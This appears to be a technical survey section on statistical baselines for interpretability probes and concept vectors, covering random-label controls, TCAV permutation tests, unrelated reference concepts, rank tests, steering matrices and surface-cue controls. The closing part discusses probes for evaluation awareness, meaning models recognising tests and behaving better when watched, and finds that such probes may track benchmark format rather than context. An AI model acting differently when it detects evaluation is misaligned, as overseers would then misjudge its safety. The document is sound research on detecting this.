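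### Concepts that are not properties of words

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Unlike words, most sentences don't recur. If each sentence gets its own random label, a probe learns nothing in training that helps it on the test set, so its held-out accuracy will be close to chance whatever its capacity. Selectivity then reduces to accuracy minus chance and adds no information.

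For a concept such as deception, the random labels would have to be assigned to something that recurs across texts. If a dataset contains honest and deceptive versions of 50 scenarios, a control task could give each scenario a random label and test the probe on new texts from the same scenarios. High accuracy would show that the probe can recognize scenarios. Using only new scenarios in the test set would prevent the probe from scoring well by recognizing scenarios from training.

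Another option is to shuffle the real labels among the texts several hundred times, repeat the whole measurement after each shuffle, and count how often a shuffled version does as well as the real one. This also works for concept vectors, including those that have no held-out accuracy. If the texts come in pairs, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. Otherwise the shuffled vectors also pick up differences between topics, which the pairing had removed from the real vector.

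### Random concepts in TCAV

Studies of image classifiers use random example sets in a similar way. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. To find out whether stripes matter for recognizing zebras, they train a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of randomly chosen images. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two. For each zebra image $x$, they then compute the sensitivity

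$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer and $h$ turns it into the network's score for "zebra". $S(x)$ is positive if a small step toward stripes would raise that score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S(x)$ is positive, so 0.5 counts as neutral.

Kim and colleagues point out that a random set of images also yields a vector, and that a test with that vector is unlikely to mean anything. They therefore train the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this filtered out a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a variant that uses random concepts as the baseline. It trains further vectors to separate one random set of images from another,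 and uses a t-test to compare their average score with the concept's. The random vectors' average score is often very close to 0.5.

Both tests compare averages, which makes them far too easy to pass. Suppose a meaningless vector has an average score of 0.51 over 500 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is $0.05/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.002, so the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5, which is highly significant. But all 500 runs use the same concept images, so repeating the runs shows only that this set of images has a stable score. Almost any set will have one that is not exactly 0.5.

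Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found this problem in practice. They picked classes that seemed unrelated to a concept, such as great white sharks for textures and aprons for colours, and TCAV's t-test declared the concept significant in every case. They replaced it with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept images, trains a vector on each shuffled version and counts

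$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffled vectors with } |s_n - 0.5| \ge |s - 0.5|}{\text{number of shuffled vectors}}$$

Here $s$ is the concept's score and $s_n$ the score of a shuffled vector. This compares the concept with the whole spread of meaningless vectors instead of their average. Pfau and colleagues also changed the score itself, by moving each activation a sizeable step along the vector and recording whether the probability of the class rose. For textures and sharks, they measured these rates of false positives before correcting for multiple tests:

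| Comparison | New score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The random-direction baseline produced more false positives than the shuffled-label baseline with either score. This fits the earlier argument that vectors fitted to arbitrary groupings, unlike isotropic directions, follow the covariance of the activations. After correction, the new score with shuffled labels produced no false positives.

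The percentages are based on few cases, apparently three textures at five layers. Some of the "false" positives may also be real, because nobody knows for certain that the network doesn't use texture to recognize sharks. But a test that comes out positive for everything is useless even if some of its results are correct.

Correcting for many tests also requires more shuffles. With 15 tests and an overall threshold of 0.05, each test needs a p-value of 0.0033 or less, so at most one of 500 shuffled vectors may match the concept's score.

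Pfau and colleagues also found that the distance of their score from neutral grew steadily toward the output. Close to the output, little computation remains and $h$ is nearly linear, so its gradient is nearly the same for every image. Any given vector, even a random one, then raises the class score for almost all images or for almost none, and its TCAV score approaches 1 or 0. Kim and colleagues had reported that a racial concept showed a stronger signal for the "ping-pong ball" class in layers closer to the output. Their finding may still be correct, but a meaningless concept would be expected to show the same increase. The average score of many random concepts would not reveal this effect, because the scores near 0 and 1 cancel and the average stays near 0.5.

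Collecting more images may not fix this. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, but that the variance of the TCAV score may not fall to zero. If an image's true sensitivity is zero, the sign of its estimated sensitivity depends on errors in the vector, and the image counts as 0 or 1 however small those errors are.

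In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace the count of positive signs with the average of $\Phi(\alpha S(x))$, where $S(x)$ is the sensitivity for image $x$, $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply it rises. An image with a sensitivity near zero then contributes about one half. They also advise training one vector on all the available images rather than dividing them among many runs, which makes each run's vector noisier. This makes scores for neutral concepts more stable, but they still need to be compared with scores for random concepts. Researchers can also put shuffled vectors through the same formula.

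### Explanations built from random concepts

Random concepts can test a measuring method as well as a particular result. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) examines methods that explain an image classifier through a handful of automatically discovered concept vectors, each weighted by importance. Such an explanation is faithful if one can use it to reconstruct the classifier's outputs, so an explanation made of random concepts should score badly on any sound measure of faithfulness.

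They compared three explanations of a ResNet-50 classifier. The perfect one consisted of the weights of the classifier's own last layer. The second kept these vectors but had random importances, and in the third both were random. The figures are the percentage of images for which the reconstruction gave the same top class as the classifier:

| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Random vectors and importances |
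|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP-Eval | 9.0 | 9.0 | 97.6 |
| ICE-Eval | 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| SURF | 100 | 97.5 | 1.3 |

C-SHAP-Eval, an earlier measure, gave the random explanation a far better score than the perfect one. It trains a small network with about a million parameters to reconstruct the outputs. Like the multilayer probes in Hewitt and Liang's study, a network with that much capacity can supply what the concepts lack. A variant of C-SHAP-Eval with a different training objective scored about 6 percent in all three cases. ICE-Eval, another earlier measure, detected random vectors but missed random importances because its formula doesn't use importances.

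SURF, Kumar and Ahuja's own proposal, is a weighted sum of the concept scores and needs no training. With random importances, it still scored 97.5 percent on top-class agreement, but other metrics got worse. For example, the correlation between the reconstructed and actual rankings of classes fell from 1.00 to 0.13. The random explanations therefore also showed that top-class agreement is a poor metric. SURF's perfect score in the first column follows from its design, because it has the same form as a final linear layer. It applies only to that layer, which limits its use for curves across a network.

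### What random labels cannot detect

Examples of a real concept, such as deceptive statements or kitchen tools, have things in common that inputs grouped at random do not. If a network gets better at separating inputs in general, probe scores for all real concepts can rise while the score for random labels stays flat. Subtracting a random-label control score therefore removes little of the generic term $\lambda_c g$.

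Suppose that in the invented case, where the score for deception rose from 0.20 to 0.35, the score on random labels stays at 0.05. Subtracting it gives a selectivity that rises from 0.15 to 0.30, so the increase is still 0.15. But the average increase for the twenty unrelated concepts is also still 0.13 after the subtraction, and a study of any one of them could report a rise in selectivity as a finding about that concept.

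Random labels can reveal some generic changes, depending on the score. If we split texts at random into two groups of $n$, the expected squared distance between the groups' mean activations is about $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. This distance grows with the norm of the activations, as does the distance between real classes. A random-label baseline would therefore reveal uniform growth in a score based on distances, but not a general improvement in a probe's accuracy.

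The random image sets in TCAV have the same limitation. Two random sets have no consistent difference, so the vector between them is mostly noise. Photographs of kitchen tools have something in common and give a similar vector in every run. That may be enough to set them apart from random sets, even if they have no special connection to zebras. This may partly explain why TCAV's score still produced 60 percent false positives against shuffled labels. Researchers have to measure both stripes and kitchen tools to find out whether stripes matter more for zebras.

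## Unrelated concepts as a baseline

Real but unrelated concepts, such as kitchen tools, can reveal the general rise that does not appear with random labels. Researchers measure many of these reference concepts in exactly the same way as the target and check whether the target still stands out.

### Above zero or above other concepts

In the invented case, the score for deception rose by 0.15. Whether it rose at all and whether it rose more than the scores of other concepts are separate questions, and the answers can differ. Genetics has names for the two. Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2020), in *Gene Set Analysis*, call a null hypothesis (the assumption of no effect that a test tries to reject) "self-contained" if it concerns only the genes of interest, and "competitive" if it states that those genes behave no differently from the rest. Writing $\Delta$ for the change in a concept's score,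 and numbering the reference concepts from 1 to $B$, the two hypotheses are:

- self-contained: $\Delta_{\text{target}} = 0$
- competitive: $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ comes from the same distribution as $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_B$

Zero can be a very poor baseline for cosine similarity. In early work for *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, averaging activations over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random pairs, because a single early token had an activation large enough to dominate every average. A cosine of 0.99 between "deception" and "lie" would have seemed high compared with zero, even though random pairs scored higher.

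*Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) sets its threshold for cosine similarity using 30 general concepts. The study built vectors for these concepts in GPT-J-6B, an older open model, and plotted the distribution of cosines between them. It counted two concepts as strongly related only if their cosine fell in the right tail of that distribution.

Many breast cancer studies asked only the self-contained question. They found that the activity of a signature, a set of genes linked to some biological mechanism, predicted how long patients survived, and concluded that the mechanism mattered in the disease. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, found that signatures unrelated to cancer also predicted survival, including one for the effects of laughter after a meal and one for social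 defeat in mice. They also compared each of 47 published signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the published signatures were not significantly better than the random sets, and 11 were worse than the median random set. The main common cause was cell proliferation, which predicts survival and correlates with the activity of more than half of the measured genes, much like the generic term $g$ in an alignment score. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the unrelated signatures had weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. But the comparison with random sets held up in a second group, where only about 30 percent of the published signatures beat the best 5 percent of random ones.

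### Thinking about a word while copying a sentence

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used unrelated words as a baseline to test whether language models, in this case versions of Anthropic's Claude, can change their internal representations on request. Each prompt gave the model a sentence to copy, such as one about an old clock ticking on a wall, and a word that had nothing to do with it, such as "aquariums". The prompt told the model either to think about aquariums while writing the sentence or not to think about them. The model wrote the same sentence in both conditions, so a difference in the activations on the sentence's tokens had to come from the instruction.

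To build a vector for a word $w$, Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the word and recorded the activation $h(w)$ at the last token before the answer. The vector is this activation minus the mean for a list $U$ of 100 other words, ranging from "desks" to "enigmas":

$$v_w = h(w) - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} h(u)$$

The subtraction removes the activations' shared mean, as in the very similar procedure of *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026). Lindsey made vectors for 50 target words and, in the same way, for 100 control words that served as reference concepts. The alignment score was the cosine between a word's vector and the activation at each token of the copied sentence. A shaded band showed the control words' cosines with the same activations for comparison.

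In Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, the score for "aquariums" was high when the model was told to think about aquariums, particularly on certain tokens. When it was told not to, the score was lower but still slightly above zero. Results for other words and sentences varied considerably. Lindsey reports that, when scores were averaged over tokens, all the Claude models represented the word above the baseline in the "think" condition and more strongly than in the "don't think" condition. Most were above the baseline even in the "don't think" condition. The gap between the conditions typically appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank toward the final layers. In the more recent models, the score was back at the baseline by the final layer, whereas in the Claude 3 models it stayed above.

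The control words and the "don't think" condition rule out different explanations. A score above the control words means that the change has to do with aquariums and not with nouns in general. But the prompt mentions aquariums and none of the control words, and Lindsey suggests that attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, may bring along a trace of any word in the prompt. The higher score could therefore mean only that the word was mentioned. The "think" and "don't think" prompts both mention aquariums, so the gap between their scores is better evidence that the instruction matters. Lindsey also tried prompts that merely stated that a thing does or doesn't exist, and the gap between these was much smaller or absent.

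In July 2026, a replication extended the experiment to 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. It used Lindsey's words and sentences and almost the same vectors, but subtracted the mean over the other concept words instead of the mean over a separate list. The replicators averaged the cosines over the tokens of the sentence and plotted them by layer. By the replicators' account, Lindsey's plots by layer used zero as the baseline, and they replaced it with a 95 percent band from the cosines of unrelated words, such as "umbrella".

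This band, described as a confidence interval, could be either an interval for the average cosine of the unrelated words or a range that contains 95 percent of their individual cosines. With 100 words, the first would be about a tenth as wide as the second, so an unrelated word could easily fall outside it. TCAV's t-test was too easy to pass for the same reason. Showing that the target stands out from other concepts requires the wider range.

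The Gemma models needed an additional correction, because a few entries of their activation vectors are extremely large. Subtracting a mean from the concept vectors does not remove these entries from the activations themselves. They increase $\|h\|$, which shrinks the cosine with every concept, and they magnify any small error in the matching entries of the concept vector. The replicators therefore computed

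$$\cos(h - \bar h_0,\; v_w)$$

where $\bar h_0$ is the mean activation over 50 prompts that only ask the model to copy a sentence. These prompts mention no word to think about, so the correction contains no information about the target. Without it, the results for Gemma were very noisy. The unrelated words would have suffered from the same problem, so it would more likely have hidden a real effect than produced a false one.

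In all 14 models, the target word was above the band in the "think" condition. In the "don't think" condition, it was close to the band but often slightly positive. The gap again generally emerged in the second half of the layers. It was somewhat smaller when the prompt offered a reward for thinking about the word instead of an instruction, and much smaller when the prompt only mentioned the word.

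To compare models, the replicators took each word's gap at its peak layer and divided it by the gap's standard deviation across sentences. They found no clear trend with model size, but could not rule one out because they had only a few models in each family. Lindsey had seen larger gaps in earlier, less capable Claude models. Even a model with 270 million parameters showed the effect, so the replicators suspect that it comes from a simple attention mechanism rather than from self-monitoring.

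In Qwen3-14B, the score for "mirrors" fell back to the baseline by the final layer, while the score for "denim" stayed above it. A study that tested only one of these words could have reported that word's pattern as a property of the model.

### Choosing the reference concepts

A reference concept should resemble the target in everything that affects the score except the property under study. The number of examples is one such factor. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the mean activations of the two classes. With $n$ examples per class, the estimated vector is $\delta$ plus an error with an expected squared length of $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/n$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. The error makes the vector longer without pointing it toward the concept, so cosines with new activations shrink by a factor of roughly

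$$\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{\|\delta\|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/n}}$$

If $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)$ is 50 times $\|\delta\|^2$, the factor is 0.95 with 1,000 examples and 0.58 with 50. A target with 1,000 examples would then score 65 percent higher than a reference with 50, even if the network represented both equally well. Venet and colleagues found a similar dependence on size in gene sets, where 26 percent of single genes predicted survival significantly, compared with more than 90 percent of random sets of over 100 genes.

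Word frequency can also matter, especially if the score is a probability. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) found that steering had no effect on one list of money words. They suggest that these words are so common in neutral text that their probability had little room to rise. Across nine concepts, the correlation between frequency and steering strength was only 0.11, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.72, so frequency could still matter a great deal.

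References should also start at about the same score as the target, because scores have a ceiling. But if the researcher keeps only concepts with low measured starting scores, some of them will have scored low by chance and will tend to rise at the next measurement regardless of what the network has learned. Choosing the references on one half of the texts and measuring them on the other half avoids this error.

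The extraction method must also be the same for every concept, including the prompts, the token position, any subtracted mean and the search for good settings. If a researcher tries five prompts for deception and keeps the one with the clearest result, they should also try five for each reference concept and keep the clearest.

Close relatives of the target don't belong on the list. Lindsey's control words include "zeppelins" and "thunder", although "dirigibles" and "lightning" are among the targets. A prompt about dirigibles presumably also raises the score for zeppelins, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Some relatives are harder to spot. Scherbakov and colleagues grouped their 1,036 concept vectors into families of similar directions, and these families combined concepts from different classes in their own classification. Depending on the model, the average cosine was 0.62 to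 0.65 for a family of 42 concepts around honesty and owning up, and 0.43 to 0.49 for one of 74 concepts around control and dominance. It was about 0.07 for random sets of the same size.

A researcher could therefore exclude every concept whose cosine with the target is above, for example, 0.3. The cutoff should also apply to strongly negative cosines, because honesty is related to deception even if its vector points the opposite way. Scherbakov and colleagues found similar families of concepts in all three of their models, and concluded that one model can be used in place of the others for broad questions about which concepts are neighbours. So researchers can look for related concepts in a different model from the one they are studying.

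Researchers should decide which concepts are unrelated to the target, here deception, before they see its curve. Otherwise, if a reference concept's score rises as much as deception's, they may be tempted to reclassify that concept as related. Maleki and colleagues report that competitive tests in genetics are very sensitive to the inclusion of irrelevant genes. A list of reference concepts has the same weakness, because adding concepts whose scores have no chance of rising can make the target stand out.

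### The rank test

The simplest way to test whether the target stands out is to count how many references do at least as well. With $B$ reference concepts, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of references at or above the target}}{B + 1}$$

The comparison can use a score at one layer or a rise over training. Suppose six of the twenty reference concepts in the invented case rose by 0.15 or more. Then $p = 7/21$, or 0.33. A third of concepts like these should rise at least as much as deception did, so its rise is unremarkable.

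If the target is no different from the $B$ references, it is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking. Its chance of being among the top $k$ is therefore $k/(B+1)$, which is the p-value for a target ranked $k$th. With 20 references, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 references, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

Leaving out the two ones and dividing the count by $B$ makes the test too lenient. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that at a nominal threshold of $\alpha$, the actual rate of false positives is then

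$$\frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B + 1}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 20 references and a threshold of 0.05, this is 2/21, or 0.095, nearly twice the intended rate. The uncorrected formula can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which would survive any correction for multiple tests. As *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out for permutation tests, the corrected formula amounts to counting the original data as one of the permutations. In the same way, the target here counts as one of the $B+1$ concepts.

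The correction also applies to the shuffled-label test of Pfau and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.0033, a concept passes the uncorrected test even if one of the 500 shuffled vectors matches its score, because the p-value is 1/500, or 0.002. With the correction, the p-value would be 2/501, or 0.004, so the concept passes only if no shuffled vector matches its score.

The ranking argument assumes that the target and the references are exchangeable, meaning that if the target were not special, swapping it with any reference would leave the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. Shuffling labels between otherwise interchangeable texts justifies this assumption. Deception was not chosen as the target, or kitchen tools as the references, by such a shuffle, so the assumption needs another justification here.

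The comparison is most misleading when the target is chosen after seeing the results. Suppose a researcher follows 50 concepts, picks the one that rose most and compares it with 20 new references. Even if all 70 concepts are alike, the one that rose most has a 50/70 chance of being among the first 50. The chosen target therefore beats all 20 references 71 percent of the time, and each time the rank test gives a p-value of 0.048.

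Even a target chosen in advance can be a different kind of concept from its references. Deception is abstract, and texts about it usually involve people with intentions, while texts about weather and kitchen tools often do not. If training improved the representation of human motives in general, deception could rank first even if the improvement was not specific to deception. The p-value would then support the claim that deception differs from these twenty concepts, but not any particular explanation of why. Adding generosity, ambition and other motives to the reference list would be more useful than adding more tools.

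References that resemble one another can also make the p-value misleading. In the extreme case where all twenty are kitchen tools whose scores rise and fall together, an unrelated target has about an even chance of beating them all, but doing so still gives a p-value of 0.048. Maleki and colleagues note a related problem in genetics, where genes in a real set tend to act together but a test based on random gene sets treats them as independent. A set can then come out as significant merely because its members are correlated.

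Padding the reference list with concepts that cannot rise lowers the p-value, while including close relatives of the target can raise it. If six of twenty references match the target, the p-value is 0.33, and adding 120 concepts that cannot rise lowers it to 7/141, just below 0.05. If the target beats all twenty references, the p-value is 0.048, but it increases to 0.095 if one of the twenty is a close relative that rises along with the target.

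Drawing the targets at random from the same pool as the references makes exchangeability much more plausible. Lindsey did something close to this by pairing randomly chosen target words with random sentences, so the general finding does not depend on one word, such as "aquariums". Random drawing doesn't help when the claim is about a specific concept, such as deception, because the p-value is then convincing only to the extent that the references are well matched to that concept.

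### Interventions and the concept-by-concept matrix

Unrelated concepts are also useful when researchers change a model's activations and observe its behaviour. In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to answer with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models typically called the word an accident. Adding the vector for "bread" to the activations on the preceding text made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the word as intended. Lindsey also added the vector for a random other word, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. When comparing models, Lindsey measured how much the matching vector reduced the number of answers calling the word an accident, relative to whichever baseline had fewer such answers, the random word's vector or no vector.

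Athmaram and colleagues compared every concept with every other in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 48 layers contains 128 small subnetworks called experts, and a router scores them and selects eight for each token. To find a concept's path through the model, they ran words that express the concept through it and recorded which expert most often had the top score at each layer. They then steered the model by adding a constant to those experts' scores in layers 16 to 31, and measured how much more likely the concept's words became as the next token. As a control, they used paths made of one randomly chosen expert per layer.

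In their main test, they built the path for religion from Chinese words and measured its effect on English ones, so that the path could not succeed just by making the model repeat the words used to build it. The path raised the probability of religion words to 7.1 times the level under a random path, and it beat each of 30 random paths. This would be a strong result by the standards of the earlier baselines.

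The researchers then steered along each of nine concepts' paths and measured the words of all nine. This gives a matrix with one row for each path and one column for each list of words. If the paths are specific, the largest values should lie on the diagonal, where a concept's path meets its own words. The values are changes in log-odds relative to a random path, so a value of +1.67 means that the odds rose about fivefold. These are the results for three of the paths:

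| Path used for steering | Effect on religion words | Effect on the path's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | +2.59 | +2.59 |
| Law | +0.70 | +0.55 |
| Nature | +1.67 | −0.40 |

The path for religion raised religion words the most, and the path for money raised money words the most, by 1.16. But the path for nature made nature words less likely and religion words much more likely. Researchers who used only this path and measured only religion words could have concluded that they had found experts for religion. A random-path baseline would not have prevented this mistake, because the values in the matrix are already relative to random paths.

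Choosing references by similarity might not have helped either. Athmaram and colleagues found that the number of experts two concepts' paths shared did not predict how much one path raised the other concept's words. The matrix can reveal such connections even when the paths' similarity does not predict them.

Religion words may simply be easy to raise, and some paths may raise almost any topic's words. To allow for both, let $M_{pc}$ be the effect of path $p$ on the words of concept $c$. The specific effect of a concept's own path can then be estimated as

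$$D_c = M_{cc} - R_c - C_c + G_c$$

Here $R_c$ is the average of the other values in the concept's row, $C_c$ is the average of the other values in its column, and $G_c$ is the average of the off-diagonal values outside that row and column. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a path raises its own concept's words by 0.55 and other words by an average of 0.30, that other paths raise the concept's words by an average of 0.40, and that the remaining off-diagonal values average 0.25. Then $D_c$ is 0.55 − 0.30 − 0.40 + 0.25, or 0.10, so most of the 0.55 effect is not specific to that pairing. This calculation assumes that the strength of a path and the responsiveness of a list of words add together.

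Filling in the matrix for nine paths takes nine sets of runs rather than 81, because each run of the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

It also allows a version of the rank test that depends less on how the concepts were chosen. The researcher randomly reassigns the nine word lists to the nine paths, averages the nine values, and repeats this a few thousand times. The p-value is the corrected share of reassignments whose average is at least as high as that of the real diagonal. Every reassignment uses each path and each list once, so strong paths and responsive words contribute the same amount to every average. A low p-value would mean that values tend to be higher when paths are paired with their own concepts' words, though one or two concepts, such as religion and money, could account for the whole effect.

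## Surface cues and closely related concepts

A target concept can outrank every unrelated concept even when the probe detects something else. Suppose most of the deceptive texts in the invented case are dialogues and most of the honest ones are plain reports. A probe could then score well by detecting quotation marks. Comparing deception with kitchen tools or weather would not reveal this if the texts for those concepts don't differ in the same way.

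For a difference of means, it is easy to see how such a surface cue gets into the concept vector. Let the cue add a vector $u$ to the activation of every text that contains it, and let it appear in a share $p_+$ of the examples and $p_-$ of the non-examples. The concept vector is then

$$v = \delta + (p_+ - p_-)\,u$$

where $\delta$ is the part due to the concept. If 80 percent of the deceptive texts are dialogues and 30 percent of the honest ones are, half of $u$ ends up in the vector for deception. Collecting more texts of the same kind does not help, because this is not a sampling error. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors for objects in images did not become more accurate with more training images, while ordinary probes did. They suspect that averaging is to blame, since one counterexample among a hundred images barely changes a mean.

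Random labels can miss the problem too, because they break the link between the cue and the label.

### What surface features alone can predict

The most direct control is a classifier that uses only surface features, such as length, punctuation or a single word. Wang and colleagues included one when they trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. In their sentences, one to four nouns of the opposite number separated the subject from the verb, as in "the labels on the bottle are". Always guessing the more common answer gave an accuracy of 0.669. A classifier that used only the last word before the verb reached 0.847, and the full probe reached 0.93 after about 1,000 training steps. The last word probably helps because it is often one of the intervening nouns, so a singular noun there suggests a plural verb.

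The difference of 0.083 gives a lower bound on how often the probe is right when the last-word classifier is wrong, though it does not measure how much grammatical information the probe uses. The last-word classifier is wrong on 15.3 percent of sentences. If both scores come from the same test sentences, the probe must be right on at least 0.083/0.153, or 54 percent, of these to reach 0.93, even if it is right on all the others. A probe that merely copied the last-word classifier would get none of them right. Researchers can measure this directly by reporting the probe's accuracy on the examples where the surface classifier fails.

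The last-word classifier doesn't use the network, so its accuracy is 0.847 at every checkpoint. Until the probe's accuracy passes that level, the last word could explain the whole increase.

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) applied a much broader surface classifier to benchmark contamination, where a model has already seen test questions during training. A contamination probe tries to separate texts the model has seen from texts it has not. Braun's classifier used text statistics, short character sequences, word embeddings that no layer had processed yet, and likelihoods from another language model. It reached an accuracy of about 0.856 on WikiMIA, a dataset that separates Wikipedia texts by date, so a high probe score on WikiMIA is poor evidence that the model remembers anything. On two parts of the Pile, the training corpus of the Pythia models, the classifier scored between 0.490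 and 0.521 at telling training texts from held-out ones, which is close to chance.

It may seem natural to subtract the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's and test whether the remainder is positive. Braun tried this on simulated activations that differed only through a surface cue, taking the largest remainder across layers. The test should have raised a false alarm 5 percent of the time:

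| Number of surface features | Accuracy of surface classifier | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53% |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 99% |

A longer list of surface cues can make a weaker baseline, because the classifier has to estimate more weights from the same number of texts and so becomes less accurate.

Braun addressed this by testing the shape of the probe's accuracy curve across layers instead of its height. The test statistic is a weighted sum of the probe's accuracies at each layer, with weights that add up to zero, so subtracting the same surface score from every layer has no effect. Braun then subtracted the same weighted sum computed for two groups of *unseen* texts that differed on the surface about as much as the original groups. In Pythia-160M, surface differences between unseen Wikipedia texts alone produced a curve that peaked in the middle layers and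 spanned 29.1 percentage points. Without this baseline, a researcher could have mistaken the peak for evidence that the model stores its memories in those layers.

Braun's protocol also requires a random-label control to catch errors in the procedure and calculates p-values by shuffling the labels. No finding of contamination survived. The four comparisons on the Pile were negative, and Braun declined to interpret the two on WikiMIA. Four more used a model whose developers had deliberately trained it on randomly chosen test questions. One of these had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the baseline. Since the developers had trained this model on some of the questions 50 times, the negative results may reflect the test's sensitivity as much as the model's memory.

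### Changing the cue while keeping the concept

A surface classifier can use only the cues the researcher thought to include. Matched pairs control for many cues at once, because the two texts in a pair are alike except for the concept. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts and applied it to four separate datasets. The prompts in each pair had the same task and similar style, length and topic, but one presented the task as a user's request and the other as part of a benchmark or test. Topic and length are unlikely to explain what such a probe learned, but words like "benchmark" still could, because they appear on only one side of each pair.

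Another approach is to change the cue only in the test data. If the cue agrees with the label in a share $q$ of ordinary examples, a probe that follows only the cue has an accuracy of $q$ on those examples. Its accuracy becomes $1-q$ if the cue is reversed, and 0.5 if the cue is assigned at random and half of the examples are instances of the concept. The accuracy of a probe that follows only the concept stays the same.

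Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this with the backgrounds of photographs. They kept the object and replaced everything around it with a random image that did not contain the object. These are the accuracies before and after, averaged over their concepts, with 0.5 as chance:

| Method | Original background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.829 | 0.551 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 |
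| Probe trained on object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 |
| Ordinary probe, ignoring position | 0.848 | 0.571 |
| Outline probe, ignoring position | 0.728 | 0.607 |

The ordinary probe lost about 85 percent of its advantage over chance. Visualizations indicated the same problem. The probe for cars responded to roads and vegetation, and the probe for buildings responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Training on outlines that mark the object's location made probes less accurate on ordinary photographs but more accurate on altered ones.

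The background may not explain the whole drop, because the objects may also have become harder to recognize. An object pasted onto a random background is unfamiliar to the network, and no method scored above 0.607 on such images. Training a new probe on images with random backgrounds would show what accuracy is still possible.

### Do evaluation-awareness probes detect tests or test formats?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If models behave better when they recognize a test, they will look safer in safety tests than they are, so researchers have built probes to detect this recognition. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared such probes with random directions and with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. But benchmark questions also have a typical layout, often with lettered answer options,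 which a length classifier cannot detect.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a two-by-two design to separate the layout from the context. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover knowledge, science and arithmetic, and the ordinary user prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For the third cell, a language model rewrote user prompts as benchmark questions. The fourth cell used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning, as evaluation prompts without the usual layout.

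Devbunova trained a standard probe on only the benchmark questions and the ordinary user prompts, matched in length, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A second probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24, along with the results that two idealized probes would give:

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | User prompts | User prompts in benchmark format |
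|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only format | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Follows only context | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Trained on all four | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe behaves almost exactly like one that follows only format. On average, changing the format moves its result by 97 percentage points, while changing the context moves it by 2. The other reported layers gave nearly the same result. Rewriting the user prompts in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe responds to layout rather than style. Some of the first rewrites accidentally included answers, and the probe classified only 55–70 percent of those in multiple-choice format as evaluation. The figure rose to 94–95 percent after Devbunova removed the answers.

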